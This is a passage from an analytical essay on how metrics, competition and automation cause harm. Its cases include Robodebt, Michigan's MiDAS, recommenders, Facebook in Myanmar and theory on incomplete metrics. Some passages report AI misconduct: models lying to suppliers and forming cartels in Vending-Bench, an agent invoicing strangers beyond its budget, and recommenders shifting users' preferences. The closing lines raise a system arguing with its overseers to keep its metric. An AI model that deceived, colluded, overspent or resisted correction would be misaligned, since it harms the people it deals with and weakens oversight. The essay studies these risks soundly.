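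The metric was money saved. A government elected in 2013 had made reducing debt a priority, and it expected a package of welfare measures in its 2015 budget to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Most of this was to come from recovering benefits that the department had supposedly overpaid to people who understated their wages.

The department had been comparing people's declared income with tax records for years. Staff treated a difference between the two as a reason to look further. Each year they picked the roughly 20,000 files with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer then read each file, contacted the person and, if necessary, required the employer to provide detailed pay records.

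Under Robodebt, software compared the records and sent the person instructions to explain any difference online. If the person did not reply or could not explain it, the software spread the employer-reported income evenly across the fortnights in the period, often a whole year. But the law based each fortnight's benefit on what the person earned in that fortnight.

Averaging could produce a debt for someone who owed nothing. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully declaring no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$500 a fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 (a simplified, invented rule), the software calculates that she was overpaid A$200 in each of the 13 fortnights. It raises a debt of A$2,600, and the department's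 10% penalty adds A$260.

To prove it, she would have needed payslips from up to five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months. Many people never saw the first letter because they had moved. The designers left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters to force people to respond online. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

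From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of files its officers used to review in a year. ACS's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports the Commission's conclusion that the decision to remove human intervention was a key factor in the harm. The debts contributed to the suicides of two young men, and the Commission was confident there had been other such tragedies.

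#### What the software contributed

Robodebt applied a fixed rule and never searched for ways to recover more money, so it was not an optimizer. The officials who designed it were the ones searching for savings. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of the system as "extremely rigid", unable to do anything outside its coded rules. Murray, Cheong and Paterson (2023), in *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, point out that the harm was entirely predictable from the start because the method was so simple.

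The rule and the staff's role changed at the same time, which makes it harder to say how much harm the automation did. The department had tried the new rule in 2015 with staff handling the cases by hand, and they too relied on the tax data when people did not answer. So putting a person in the process was not enough if that person had to follow the same rule. But staff working by hand could hardly have sent 20,000 notices a week. The old system had been restrained partly by officers who checked the facts and partly by how few files they could get through, and automation removed both limits.

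There was pressure even without rivals. Ministers wanted savings, and competition for votes probably played a part, since the Commission called anti-welfare rhetoric "easy populism, useful for campaign purposes". But competition for votes cannot explain the timing by itself, because the Commission also found that such rhetoric was old and common to both sides of politics. Officers had kept checking files during earlier rounds of it.

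#### How officials kept it going

Officials repeatedly showed poor judgment in designing the scheme. In 2014, government lawyers warned that income averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues in another department while preparing that proposal, and that a second had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, an independent watchdog, in 2017. It judged both acts to be serious corrupt conduct and cleared four other people of corruption.

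Outside rules eventually stopped the practice, but slowly. Tribunal members canceled some of the debts because averaging could not prove them. The department corrected those cases and kept averaging everyone else's income, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish its decisions. In 2019 two people took their cases to the Federal Court, and the government's most senior legal adviser concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and canceled debts of A$1.751 billion.

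The scheme also failed by its own metric. The department overestimated the number and size of the debts, and had to hire many temporary staff to deal with inquiries. Robodebt has now cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). People who ask for an individual assessment under the settlement will wait until at least mid-2028 for payment, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. A company that misjudged its revenue this badly might have lost money and customers and changed course. The department had no customers to lose, so competition did not restrain it, just as it had not put pressure on it.

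### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency is a second case of an organization without competitors, and it offers better evidence of what staff contributed. The agency was short of money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and an auditor found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The agency commissioned a system called MiDAS, which from October 2013 looked for claims where the worker's information did not match the employer's.

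In many cases, MiDAS then made a finding of fraud with no person involved. The agency found more than 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average, Michigan Public (2015) reported. The penalty was four times the supposed overpayment, plus interest. People lost homes, cars and tax refunds. The agency stopped making computer-only findings in August 2015, and trained staff now make all fraud findings, according to the agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

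The state then reviewed the findings that people had not appealed, and the Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the results.

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share reversed on review |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Investigators seem to have prevented many false accusations. The difference may overstate their benefit, because cases were not assigned at random and investigators may have received the ones with better evidence. Even so, 44% is a very high error rate for a process that involves a person, and it fits Ben Green's argument that officials are poor at noticing when an algorithm is wrong.

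These cases show that software can make an organization with no competitors much harsher. Fraud findings rose sharply soon after MiDAS arrived, which is hard to explain without the software. But both agencies also badly needed money or had orders to find it. An agency that automated without a savings target might have sent borderline cases to an officer.

### Recommenders with another aim

Public broadcasters automate under less commercial pressure because most do not depend mainly on advertising. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Inform, educate, entertain... and recommend* (2022) studied their recommenders, including the BBC's. It found that private companies use recommenders to maximize metrics such as engagement and time spent, whereas the law requires public broadcasters to serve values such as universality, independence and diversity, so their recommenders have different objectives.

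Someone still has to turn a value like diversity into a number. A presentation by Grün (2023) of the German broadcaster ZDF lists four such metrics alongside the usual measures of how well a recommender predicts what people will watch:

- **Coverage:** how much of the catalog the software recommends.
- **Novelty:** how often it recommends niche programs.
- **Diversity:** how varied its recommendations are.
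- **Serendipity:** how often it recommends something outside a viewer's known interests.

If a catalog has 10,000 programs and the software recommends 2,500 of them to somebody, coverage is 25%. Coverage and serendipity are proxies too, and a strong optimizer could score well on them in absurd ways. Picking programs at random, for example, would do well on both, but few people would watch the results. ZDF therefore needs both kinds of metric, each checking the other.

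Grün describes how ZDF used software to replace choices that staff had made by hand for a row of newly available programs. The software uses a multi-armed bandit, a method that mostly shows whatever has done well so far but keeps trying other options to learn more. ZDF wanted this exploration to improve the public-service metrics. A company could use the same method to find whatever keeps people watching longest.

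At ARD, another German public broadcaster, Hauck, Huber and colleagues (2025) compared several recommenders. A modern neural network predicted past viewing best, but in a live test an older, simpler method, based on which programs the same people tend to watch, did best on both engagement and public-value metrics. In that test, the broadcaster did not have to give up viewing to fulfill its public duties. The comparison covered only a few methods on one service, so the two aims could still conflict with other methods or on other services.

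Public broadcasters are only partly sheltered from competition. The Ada Lovelace Institute found that they use recommenders to stay competitive, and *Public service algorithms* (Iordache, Martin and Johnson, 2025) notes that commercial streaming services made personalization popular. A broadcaster that hardly anyone watches may also struggle to justify its funding.

This evidence shows that automation does not determine the metric. It can't show that weak competition makes recommenders gentler on viewers, because ZDF and ARD recommend professionally made programs that editors have already approved, while Instagram ranks posts from anyone. Nobody has compared the effects of the two kinds of recommender on similar viewers.

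### A market in the lives of mice

*Morals and Markets* (Falk and Szech, 2013) reports an experiment on competition among people, with no software involved. Participants could accept money and let a mouse die, or refuse the money and save the mouse. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, according to BioEdge, and the experimenters bought and housed the ones participants saved.

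When people decided alone, 46% let a mouse die for 10 euros. In a second version, a seller who had been given a mouse bargained with a buyer, and the mouse died if they made a deal. 72% of sellers agreed to 10 euros or less. In a third version, nine sellers and seven buyers traded in one market, so at least two sellers went without a deal. In that market, 76% of sellers agreed to 10 euros or less, as Common Cause Foundation's *The Mouse Paradigm* also reports.

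Falk and Szech conclude that markets erode moral values. Szech suggests that traders focus on profit, share the guilt with the other side and see other people doing the same. But the share rose by 26 percentage points when a single buyer appeared and by only about 4 more when rival sellers joined. The experiment is therefore better evidence that making a deal with another person weakens scruples than that competition does.

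The conclusion has also drawn criticism. *Of Morals, Markets and Mice* (Breyer and Weimann, 2013) argues that the results should be read the opposite way. A critique in the journal *Libertarian Papers*, also titled *Morals and Markets*, objects that the experimenters changed more than one thing between versions, and that participants may have behaved as they thought the experimenters expected. The objection about changing more than one thing is strong, because moving from a private choice to a market adds a partner, a negotiation and a variable price all at once, so it is unclear which made the difference.

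Even in the largest market, about a quarter of the sellers refused to let their mouse die for 10 euros or less. Their refusal saved their own mouse but didn't stop other sellers from trading, much as honest employees at Wells Fargo could not protect their colleagues' customers.

### Users who would pay to close the app

Competition is supposed to protect customers because they can leave. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) tested whether this works for TikTok and Instagram, using college students and real payments. They asked students how much they would have to be paid to give up the app while other students kept it, and how much they would pay, or have to be paid, for everyone to give it up together.

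In a 2023 version of the study, Bursztyn and colleagues report that the average user wanted $59 to leave TikTok for four weeks while others stayed, and $47 to leave Instagram. The same users would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Their willingness to pay for this suggests that the apps made them worse off, although the first pair of figures alone would suggest the opposite. Part of the money they wanted for leaving on their own was compensation for being left out while their friends stayed.

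Competition restrains the feed less because a student who dislikes what Instagram has become cannot leave without losing touch with people who remain. The company can therefore push engagement further before users go. Heavy use is also a worse proxy for value than Zuckerberg suggested when he defended time spent as a metric, since people may use an app heavily and still wish it did not exist.

The trap does not depend on automated ranking. A time-ordered Instagram could have the same effect if everyone's friends were on it, though Bursztyn and colleagues did not test one. They studied students, who probably care more than most people about what their classmates are doing. The study helps explain why users put up with more aggressive feeds, but it offers little evidence on whether competition or automation made the feeds that way.

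### A verdict on each case

Neither cause is necessary. Wells Fargo's staff opened false accounts with no software choosing their actions, and Robodebt had no competitors.

Competition is the main cause of the race for speed in high-frequency trading, since batch auctions would remove most of the reward for being first even if trading stayed automated. Automation determines the speed at which firms compete. The Nasdaq dealers, by contrast, held back from quoting better prices, but only while they avoided competing.

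For rents, the evidence points to automation, since leasing agents already faced rivals across the street and still pushed rents less hard than the software did. At the German gas stations, the software's effect depended on whether there was a competitor. In both markets the software seems to have weakened competition, whereas the usual fear is that rivals will drive each other to extremes.

In advertising, the software skewed who was shown job ads. Much of the leniency toward scams came from managers, even though some of their main rivals were stricter.

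Competition and automation are hardest to separate as causes for social media feeds. Facebook's fear of losing users and Instagram's rivalry with TikTok fit the competition hypothesis, but rivals did not force Facebook to reward angry reactions, since it lost no measurable activity when it stopped. Competition probably explains much of why managers wanted more engagement, and automation allowed the metric they chose to shape every user's feed.

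The cases of Gawker's writers and Wells Fargo's branch staff suggest that an organization can pursue a metric hard without automation if its staff are under enough pressure. Managers set the targets in both places, and it is unclear how much rival banks influenced those at Wells Fargo.

For language models, the metric seems to matter more than competition, since several models lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench while playing alone. Moloch's Bargain attributes dishonesty to competition for an audience but did not isolate the effect of competition. Claudius also had no rivals and was too generous, so software is not ruthless by default. How software behaves depends on its training and on whom it deals with, much as Robodebt's conduct depended on a rule officials wrote.

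### What a decisive test would vary

A good test would independently vary who decides and whether rivals are present, and keep everything else the same. Vending-Bench comes close, because it already runs with and without rivals. It would need human players with the same instructions and information, and pay tied to the same bank balance. Researchers would randomly assign people and models to play alone or in competition, then count the lies, refused refunds and price agreements in all four groups. If rivals worsened the models' conduct more than the people's, competition and automation would be strengthening each other.

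Such a test should also separate the things that automation changes. The researchers could limit one group of models to as many decisions a day as a person can make, to show how much of the difference comes from volume. Another group could apply a fixed rule written by the human players, as Robodebt applied its designers' rule, to show how much comes from searching for better actions. When players pass up a profitable action, the researchers should ask whether they noticed it and why they declined, so that they can tell scruples from missed opportunities.

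A simulation has no real victims, so people may lie more freely in it than they would at work. A retailer with shops in many towns could run a more realistic version by letting software set prices in a random half of them. It could not assign rivals at random, but it could compare towns with and without a competing shop and track what changed when a competitor opened or closed. The trial would have to last well over a year, because margins at the German gas stations were slow to rise.

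## How a small set of permitted actions limits the harm

However hard an organization pushes its metric, its software can use only the actions in its action space. This gives a simple guarantee. Call the set of permitted actions A, and let h(a) be the direct harm that action a does. If the software has to choose from A, then

harm done ≤ the largest h(a) for any action a in A.

The limit on harm holds for every metric and every optimizer, because even a perfect optimizer can choose only from the permitted actions. The actual harm may be far below the limit, since the highest-scoring action is rarely the most harmful one. If harms add up across actions, the limit for n actions is n times the limit for one.

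Suppose an advertiser gives an automated bidder a spending cap of $100 a day. The bidder may get the value of every ad wrong, or buy thousands of worthless clicks because clicks are its metric, but it can't lose the advertiser more than $100 a day, or $700 between weekly checks of the results. The advertiser can know this without understanding the bidding formula. However, something outside the bidder has to enforce the cap. Knight Capital's account had a limit, but no software enforced it.

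The cap also protects only the advertiser. At $10 per thousand views, a $100 daily cap lets the bidder buy 10,000 views. If the ad is for a fake investment and one viewer in 10,000 loses $5,000 to it, the day's harm is 50 times the cap, even though the bidder only bought advertising space.

Direct harm depends only on the action, whereas this loss depended on how a viewer responded. Facebook's ranking could only order posts, but publishers responded by writing angrier ones. Many copies of a program can also have effects that a single copy can't. A tenant can escape a rent increase in one building by moving across the street, but not if the same software raises the rent there too. A system may also gradually change the people it measures, so that an action with little effect on the first day has a larger one a year later.

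### Recommenders that change their users

A news site may reward its recommender for predicting clicks correctly. The recommender can then raise its score by predicting better, or by making its users easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a system will start to change its users.

Suppose a site has 50 sports fans, who click on the sports story in 90% of their visits, and 50 readers with mixed tastes, who click on it in 50% of theirs. If everyone visits equally often, a recommender that always predicts a click on sports is right 70% of the time. If the readers with mixed tastes get bored and leave, its accuracy rises to 90% without any change in how it makes predictions.

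A recommender that learns only from the current click is not rewarded for having driven somebody away last month. Krueger and colleagues tested whether this protection holds when the training changes. In their test, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Defecting scores half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's score by a full point. A program that maximizes only its current score should always defect, and ordinary training produced programs that nearly always did.

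The researchers then trained many programs side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Although the rewards had not changed, the programs now often learned to cooperate, giving up points now for more later. Cooperation is harmless in this game, but a recommender that gives up some of its current score for a higher one later may do so by making its users more predictable.

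On a simulated news site, where the recommender chose only which type of article to put at the top, the same selection procedure made the recommender accurate sooner but also made it change users' interests faster and further. This shows that a new training method can lead a system to exploit its influence over users even when the metric and the permitted actions stay the same. Krueger and colleagues designed the simulation so that seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, so the result can't show that real news sites change their readers this way. Moving the programs between separate copies of the environment, so that none benefited from changes it had made, largely solved the problem in the game but did not work well on the news site.

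Social media companies select new feeds in a similar way, by testing them. The very short tests common at Meta may weaken the incentive to change users, because users have little time to change.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose checking whether a recommender would shift users' preferences before it is launched (*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, 2022). They train a model on users' past choices to estimate each person's preferences and how they change. They then simulate the same people using the new recommender, and estimate how much those people would have liked its choices if their preferences had stayed the same.

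Suppose a user's enjoyment of cooking videos is 0.8 and of political videos 0.2, and after months of political videos the figures are 0.3 and 0.9. The feed has improved by the user's present tastes, because a political video now scores higher than a cooking video did at the start, but a political video scores only 0.2 by the original tastes. People also change their tastes for good reasons, so Carroll and colleagues add a comparison with the tastes the user would have developed from random recommendations.

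The table gives their results for simulated users. Each recommender could choose from only six types of list.

| What the recommender maximized | Engagement | Its choices judged by original tastes | Judged by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

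The long-term recommender got more engagement by moving people toward tastes that were easier to satisfy. The penalty prevented much of this but cut engagement by 30%, which a company might refuse to accept. Carroll and colleagues designed the setting so that manipulation would increase engagement, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about real feeds. Still, the recommender could move people's preferences a long way by choosing among only six lists.

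### Facebook in Myanmar

Myanmar is the hardest case for the idea that narrow software does limited damage. In August 2017, the country's security forces began a campaign against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in northern Rakhine State. They killed thousands of people, committed rape and torture, and burned hundreds of villages. More than 700,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh. For years, the military and Buddhist nationalist groups had used Facebook to portray the Rohingya as invaders and less than human.

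A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that social media had played a significant role in Myanmar. It called Facebook "a useful instrument for those seeking to spread hate" in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet, and it described the company's response as slow and ineffective. Time reported that the mission's chair, Marzuki Darusman, had earlier spoken of a "determining role", but the mission's report did not determine how far posts had led to violence, and the mission asked for an independent study.

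Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) goes further, concluding that Meta "substantially contributed" to the abuses because its algorithms promoted incitement and delivered it to the people most likely to act on it. The UN mission had not examined the algorithms. One of its members, Chris Sidoti, told Amnesty that the mission had no information at the time about how they worked.

Some of Amnesty's evidence shows that maximizing the metric worked against the company's own intentions. After riots in Mandalay in 2014, Facebook released stickers with a message of peace for people to add to hateful posts. According to an activist involved, the algorithm counted each sticker as a sign that people enjoyed the post, so the stickers spread the hatred further. In 2020 Meta investigated a video by the nationalist monk U Wirathu, whom it had banned two years earlier. Over 70% of the views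 came from software that automatically played the video after another one ended.

Facebook's software ordered posts, played videos and recommended groups. It could only choose what to show people, so it could not invent a rumor about the Rohingya or burn down a house.

#### Meta's response

For years Meta described itself as a neutral platform that malicious people had misused, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022). Its staff said that in mid-2014 only one Burmese-speaking content moderator was working on Myanmar, from Dublin. The UN mission reported a post against a human rights defender, under which people were calling for his death. It did so four times, and each time Facebook replied that the post broke no rule.

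In 2018 Facebook paid for an outside assessment and accepted its conclusion that the company wasn't "doing enough" to stop people from using Facebook to incite violence in Myanmar. Warofka (2018), in *An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar*, listed the improvements, including 99 new reviewers who spoke the country's languages. In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech there. It found 63% of them itself, up from 13% in late 2017. Warofka also relayed the assessors' view that Facebook alone could not fix human rights in Myanmar. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment anodyne and disputed news reports that had treated it as a confession.

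Amnesty objects that these measures mostly concerned content moderation and did not change the ranking. That is largely fair, but Warofka did announce that Facebook would show sensational posts from Myanmar to fewer people, which is a change to ranking. When Amnesty asked what the company had done before 2017, Meta declined to answer because of lawsuits. In one, two women allege that Facebook's algorithms contributed to the destruction of their villages. They have asked a full US appeals court to rehear the case, and Meta opposes this, according to Law360's *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*. The dispute again concerns Section 230.

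#### How much was due to the ranking?

Soldiers under a single command carried out most of the violence, and the state had been excluding the Rohingya since the 1960s, long before Facebook. People also organized much of the propaganda. *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, 2024) studied the military's role in it, using 43 Facebook pages from the second half of 2017. The International Court of Justice found in its November 2026 judgment that the military "broadly spread hatred of the Rohingya through the Facebook military network" (quoted in Staschen, 2026).

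Researchers cannot compare Myanmar with an otherwise identical country where Facebook showed posts in chronological order. The internal documents Amnesty cites mostly concern other countries or later years, and its witnesses could describe the hatred in their feeds but not how much of it the ranking had added. Victoire Rio, a researcher who had worked with activists in Myanmar, wrote that it is hard to tie the events of 2017 to particular posts, but she had no doubt that the long campaigns on Facebook had helped build public support for the army.

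A study of the Rwandan genocide, which Amnesty cites, had a better comparison because only some villages could receive a radio station that broadcast hatred. Killings were an estimated 65–77% higher in those villages. This suggests that propaganda can increase killing, but a radio station has no ranking algorithm. In Myanmar, too, the military's access to a dominant medium may have mattered more than the order of the posts. The ranking probably enlarged the audience for incitement, but nobody knows by how much.

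However much the software contributed to the violence against the Rohingya, its small set of permitted actions gave them little protection. Showing one person a hateful post does limited direct harm, but that limit does not extend to what an army and its supporters do afterward.

### When the metric leaves something out

Limits on a system's actions also matter in the theory of incomplete metrics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked how bad the result can get when a metric omits something people value. Their main theorem rests on these assumptions:

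- People value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better.
- Every attribute uses limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.
- The metric counts only some of the attributes, and it rises whenever any of those increases.
- The optimizer continues until the metric is as high as it can go.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

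Under these assumptions, the optimizer will end at or below any given level of value, however terrible, if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, conversely, if the last assumption fails, at least one incomplete metric does not lead to this result.

In Neth's example, the true value is happiness plus beauty, x + y, but the optimizer maximizes only happiness, x. The two are limited so that 2ˣ + 2ʸ cannot exceed 20. If beauty cannot fall below zero, the true value ends at 4.25. If beauty could fall to −10, the optimizer would lower it that far to gain another 0.07 of happiness, and the true value would be −5.68. If beauty could fall to −100, the true value would be −95.68. A small set of permitted actions can prevent this by limiting how far the software can reduce whatever the metric omits.

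The limit on resources stops happiness from growing forever, but it is also why raising happiness eventually reduces beauty. With unlimited resources, the optimizer could raise happiness without reducing anything else.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two remedies. One is to forbid the optimizer to change anything the metric omits, so that every gain in the metric would be a real gain. If it started with two units each of happiness and beauty, it could raise happiness only to 4 and would have to leave beauty at 2, for a true value of 6. But designers would need to protect things they had not thought to list.

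The other remedy is to correct the metric repeatedly. At 4 units of happiness and 2 of beauty, a small gain in beauty takes a quarter of the resources needed for the same gain in happiness. An overseer who notices this can switch the metric to beauty. True value then rises until there are about 3.32 units of each, where the overseer should stop. If the overseer returns too late, the optimizer will have sacrificed happiness for beauty instead.

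This guarantee requires an optimizer that wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it, and does not interfere when they change its metric. If the optimizer might destroy a great deal of beauty for a trace of happiness, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. Knight's software acted too quickly to meet the second condition. The model also assumes an overseer who wants what is good for everyone, but Meta's managers, who could correct the feed at any time, had their own metric to protect.

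A metric can fail even if it includes everything people care about. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives one constructed example, in which the metric is correct except for a small reward for reaching a step on the way to the goal. The optimizer stays at that step and collects the reward indefinitely, because after reaching the goal it would have to wait a long time to earn more.

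### What the software could do and what stopped it

The cases so far differ a good deal in how the harm spread beyond the software's own actions and in what stopped it.

| Case | Permitted actions | Route to wider harm | What stopped or reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's feed | Rank posts | Publishers and parties wrote angrier posts | Staff changed some weights after about three years |
| Facebook in Myanmar | Rank and recommend posts, groups and videos | The military and its supporters spread incitement and acted on it | Bans and more reviewers, after the killings |
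| Housing ads | Set bids that decide who sees an ad | Some groups saw fewer offers | A settlement with numerical targets |
| The 2010 Flash Crash | Sell futures | Other programs traded on the falling price | A preset pause and, in single shares, people |
| Knight Capital | Send share orders | Millions of repeated orders | Staff, after 45 minutes |
| RealPage | Recommend rents and, if allowed, approve them | Many landlords used the same software | A proposed settlement and state laws |
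| Robodebt | Calculate and demand debts | 20,000 notices a week to people who had to disprove them | Court cases and legal advice, after four years |
| The flattering ChatGPT update | Write replies | Users may have acted on bad advice | OpenAI restored the earlier version within days |

The Flash Crash is the only case in the table where a limit set in advance did much to reduce the harm. But the table includes only cases that went wrong. When a spending cap keeps a loss small, nobody holds an inquiry, so such limits succeed more often than the record shows.

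"Reduced" also overstates the change in Myanmar. Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026) reports 612 posts with actionable hate speech, found in a year of monitoring Facebook, Telegram and TikTok. New Mandala's *Online hate endangers the Rohingya as ICJ rules* (2026) argues that social media companies have scaled back content moderation while hatred of Rohingya refugees grows in neighboring countries.

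### Text, money and tools

Language models have far more possible actions. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ sequences of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but nobody can search the rest for the most harmful one, so the guarantee, though still true, is nearly useless. Developers instead have to train the model to avoid harmful text or filter out harmful text after the model writes it. As the ad writer trained on clicks showed, they can catch gibberish more easily than a fluent lie.

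A spending cap limits a language model's spending just as it limits a bidder's, but a model that can write to people may find other ways to get money. One of Bottleneck Labs' agents sent strangers invoices for about 41 times its budget. In the version of Vending-Bench where models could email competitors, several formed cartels, although their metric was still the bank balance. That version added the competitors as well as email, so it is only a rough test of the effect of adding a permission.

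Some tools also let a system expand what it can do. An agent may gain new abilities by opening accounts, hiring people or running programs it has written. A useful limit then has to cover everything the agent could do through its permitted actions, which is much harder to work out than a list of the actions themselves.

The harm in past cases may have been limited because the software could do so little. Facebook and the officials behind Robodebt took years to change course, so correction came too slowly to explain why the harm was not worse in the meantime. If the limits on the software are the explanation, harm should grow as systems receive more permissions, even where courts and regulators work well, and the past cases would be less reassuring about those systems.

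The other explanation is that institutions limit the harm. Facebook used much the same kind of software in Myanmar as in the United States, with far worse consequences. It faced journalists, courts and state attorneys general in the United States. The UN mission found that Myanmar's military stood above the law and punished its critics. The two countries also differ in almost every other way, but it is hard to explain the contrast by what the software was permitted to do. On this view, a more capable system could be reasonably safe where someone can detect the harm and force a correction.

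Both explanations are probably partly right, because narrow software is also easier to correct. When Facebook's staff set the weight of the angry reaction to zero, the ranking software had no way to produce arguments against the change, but a system that writes text could give its overseers reasons to leave its metric alone.
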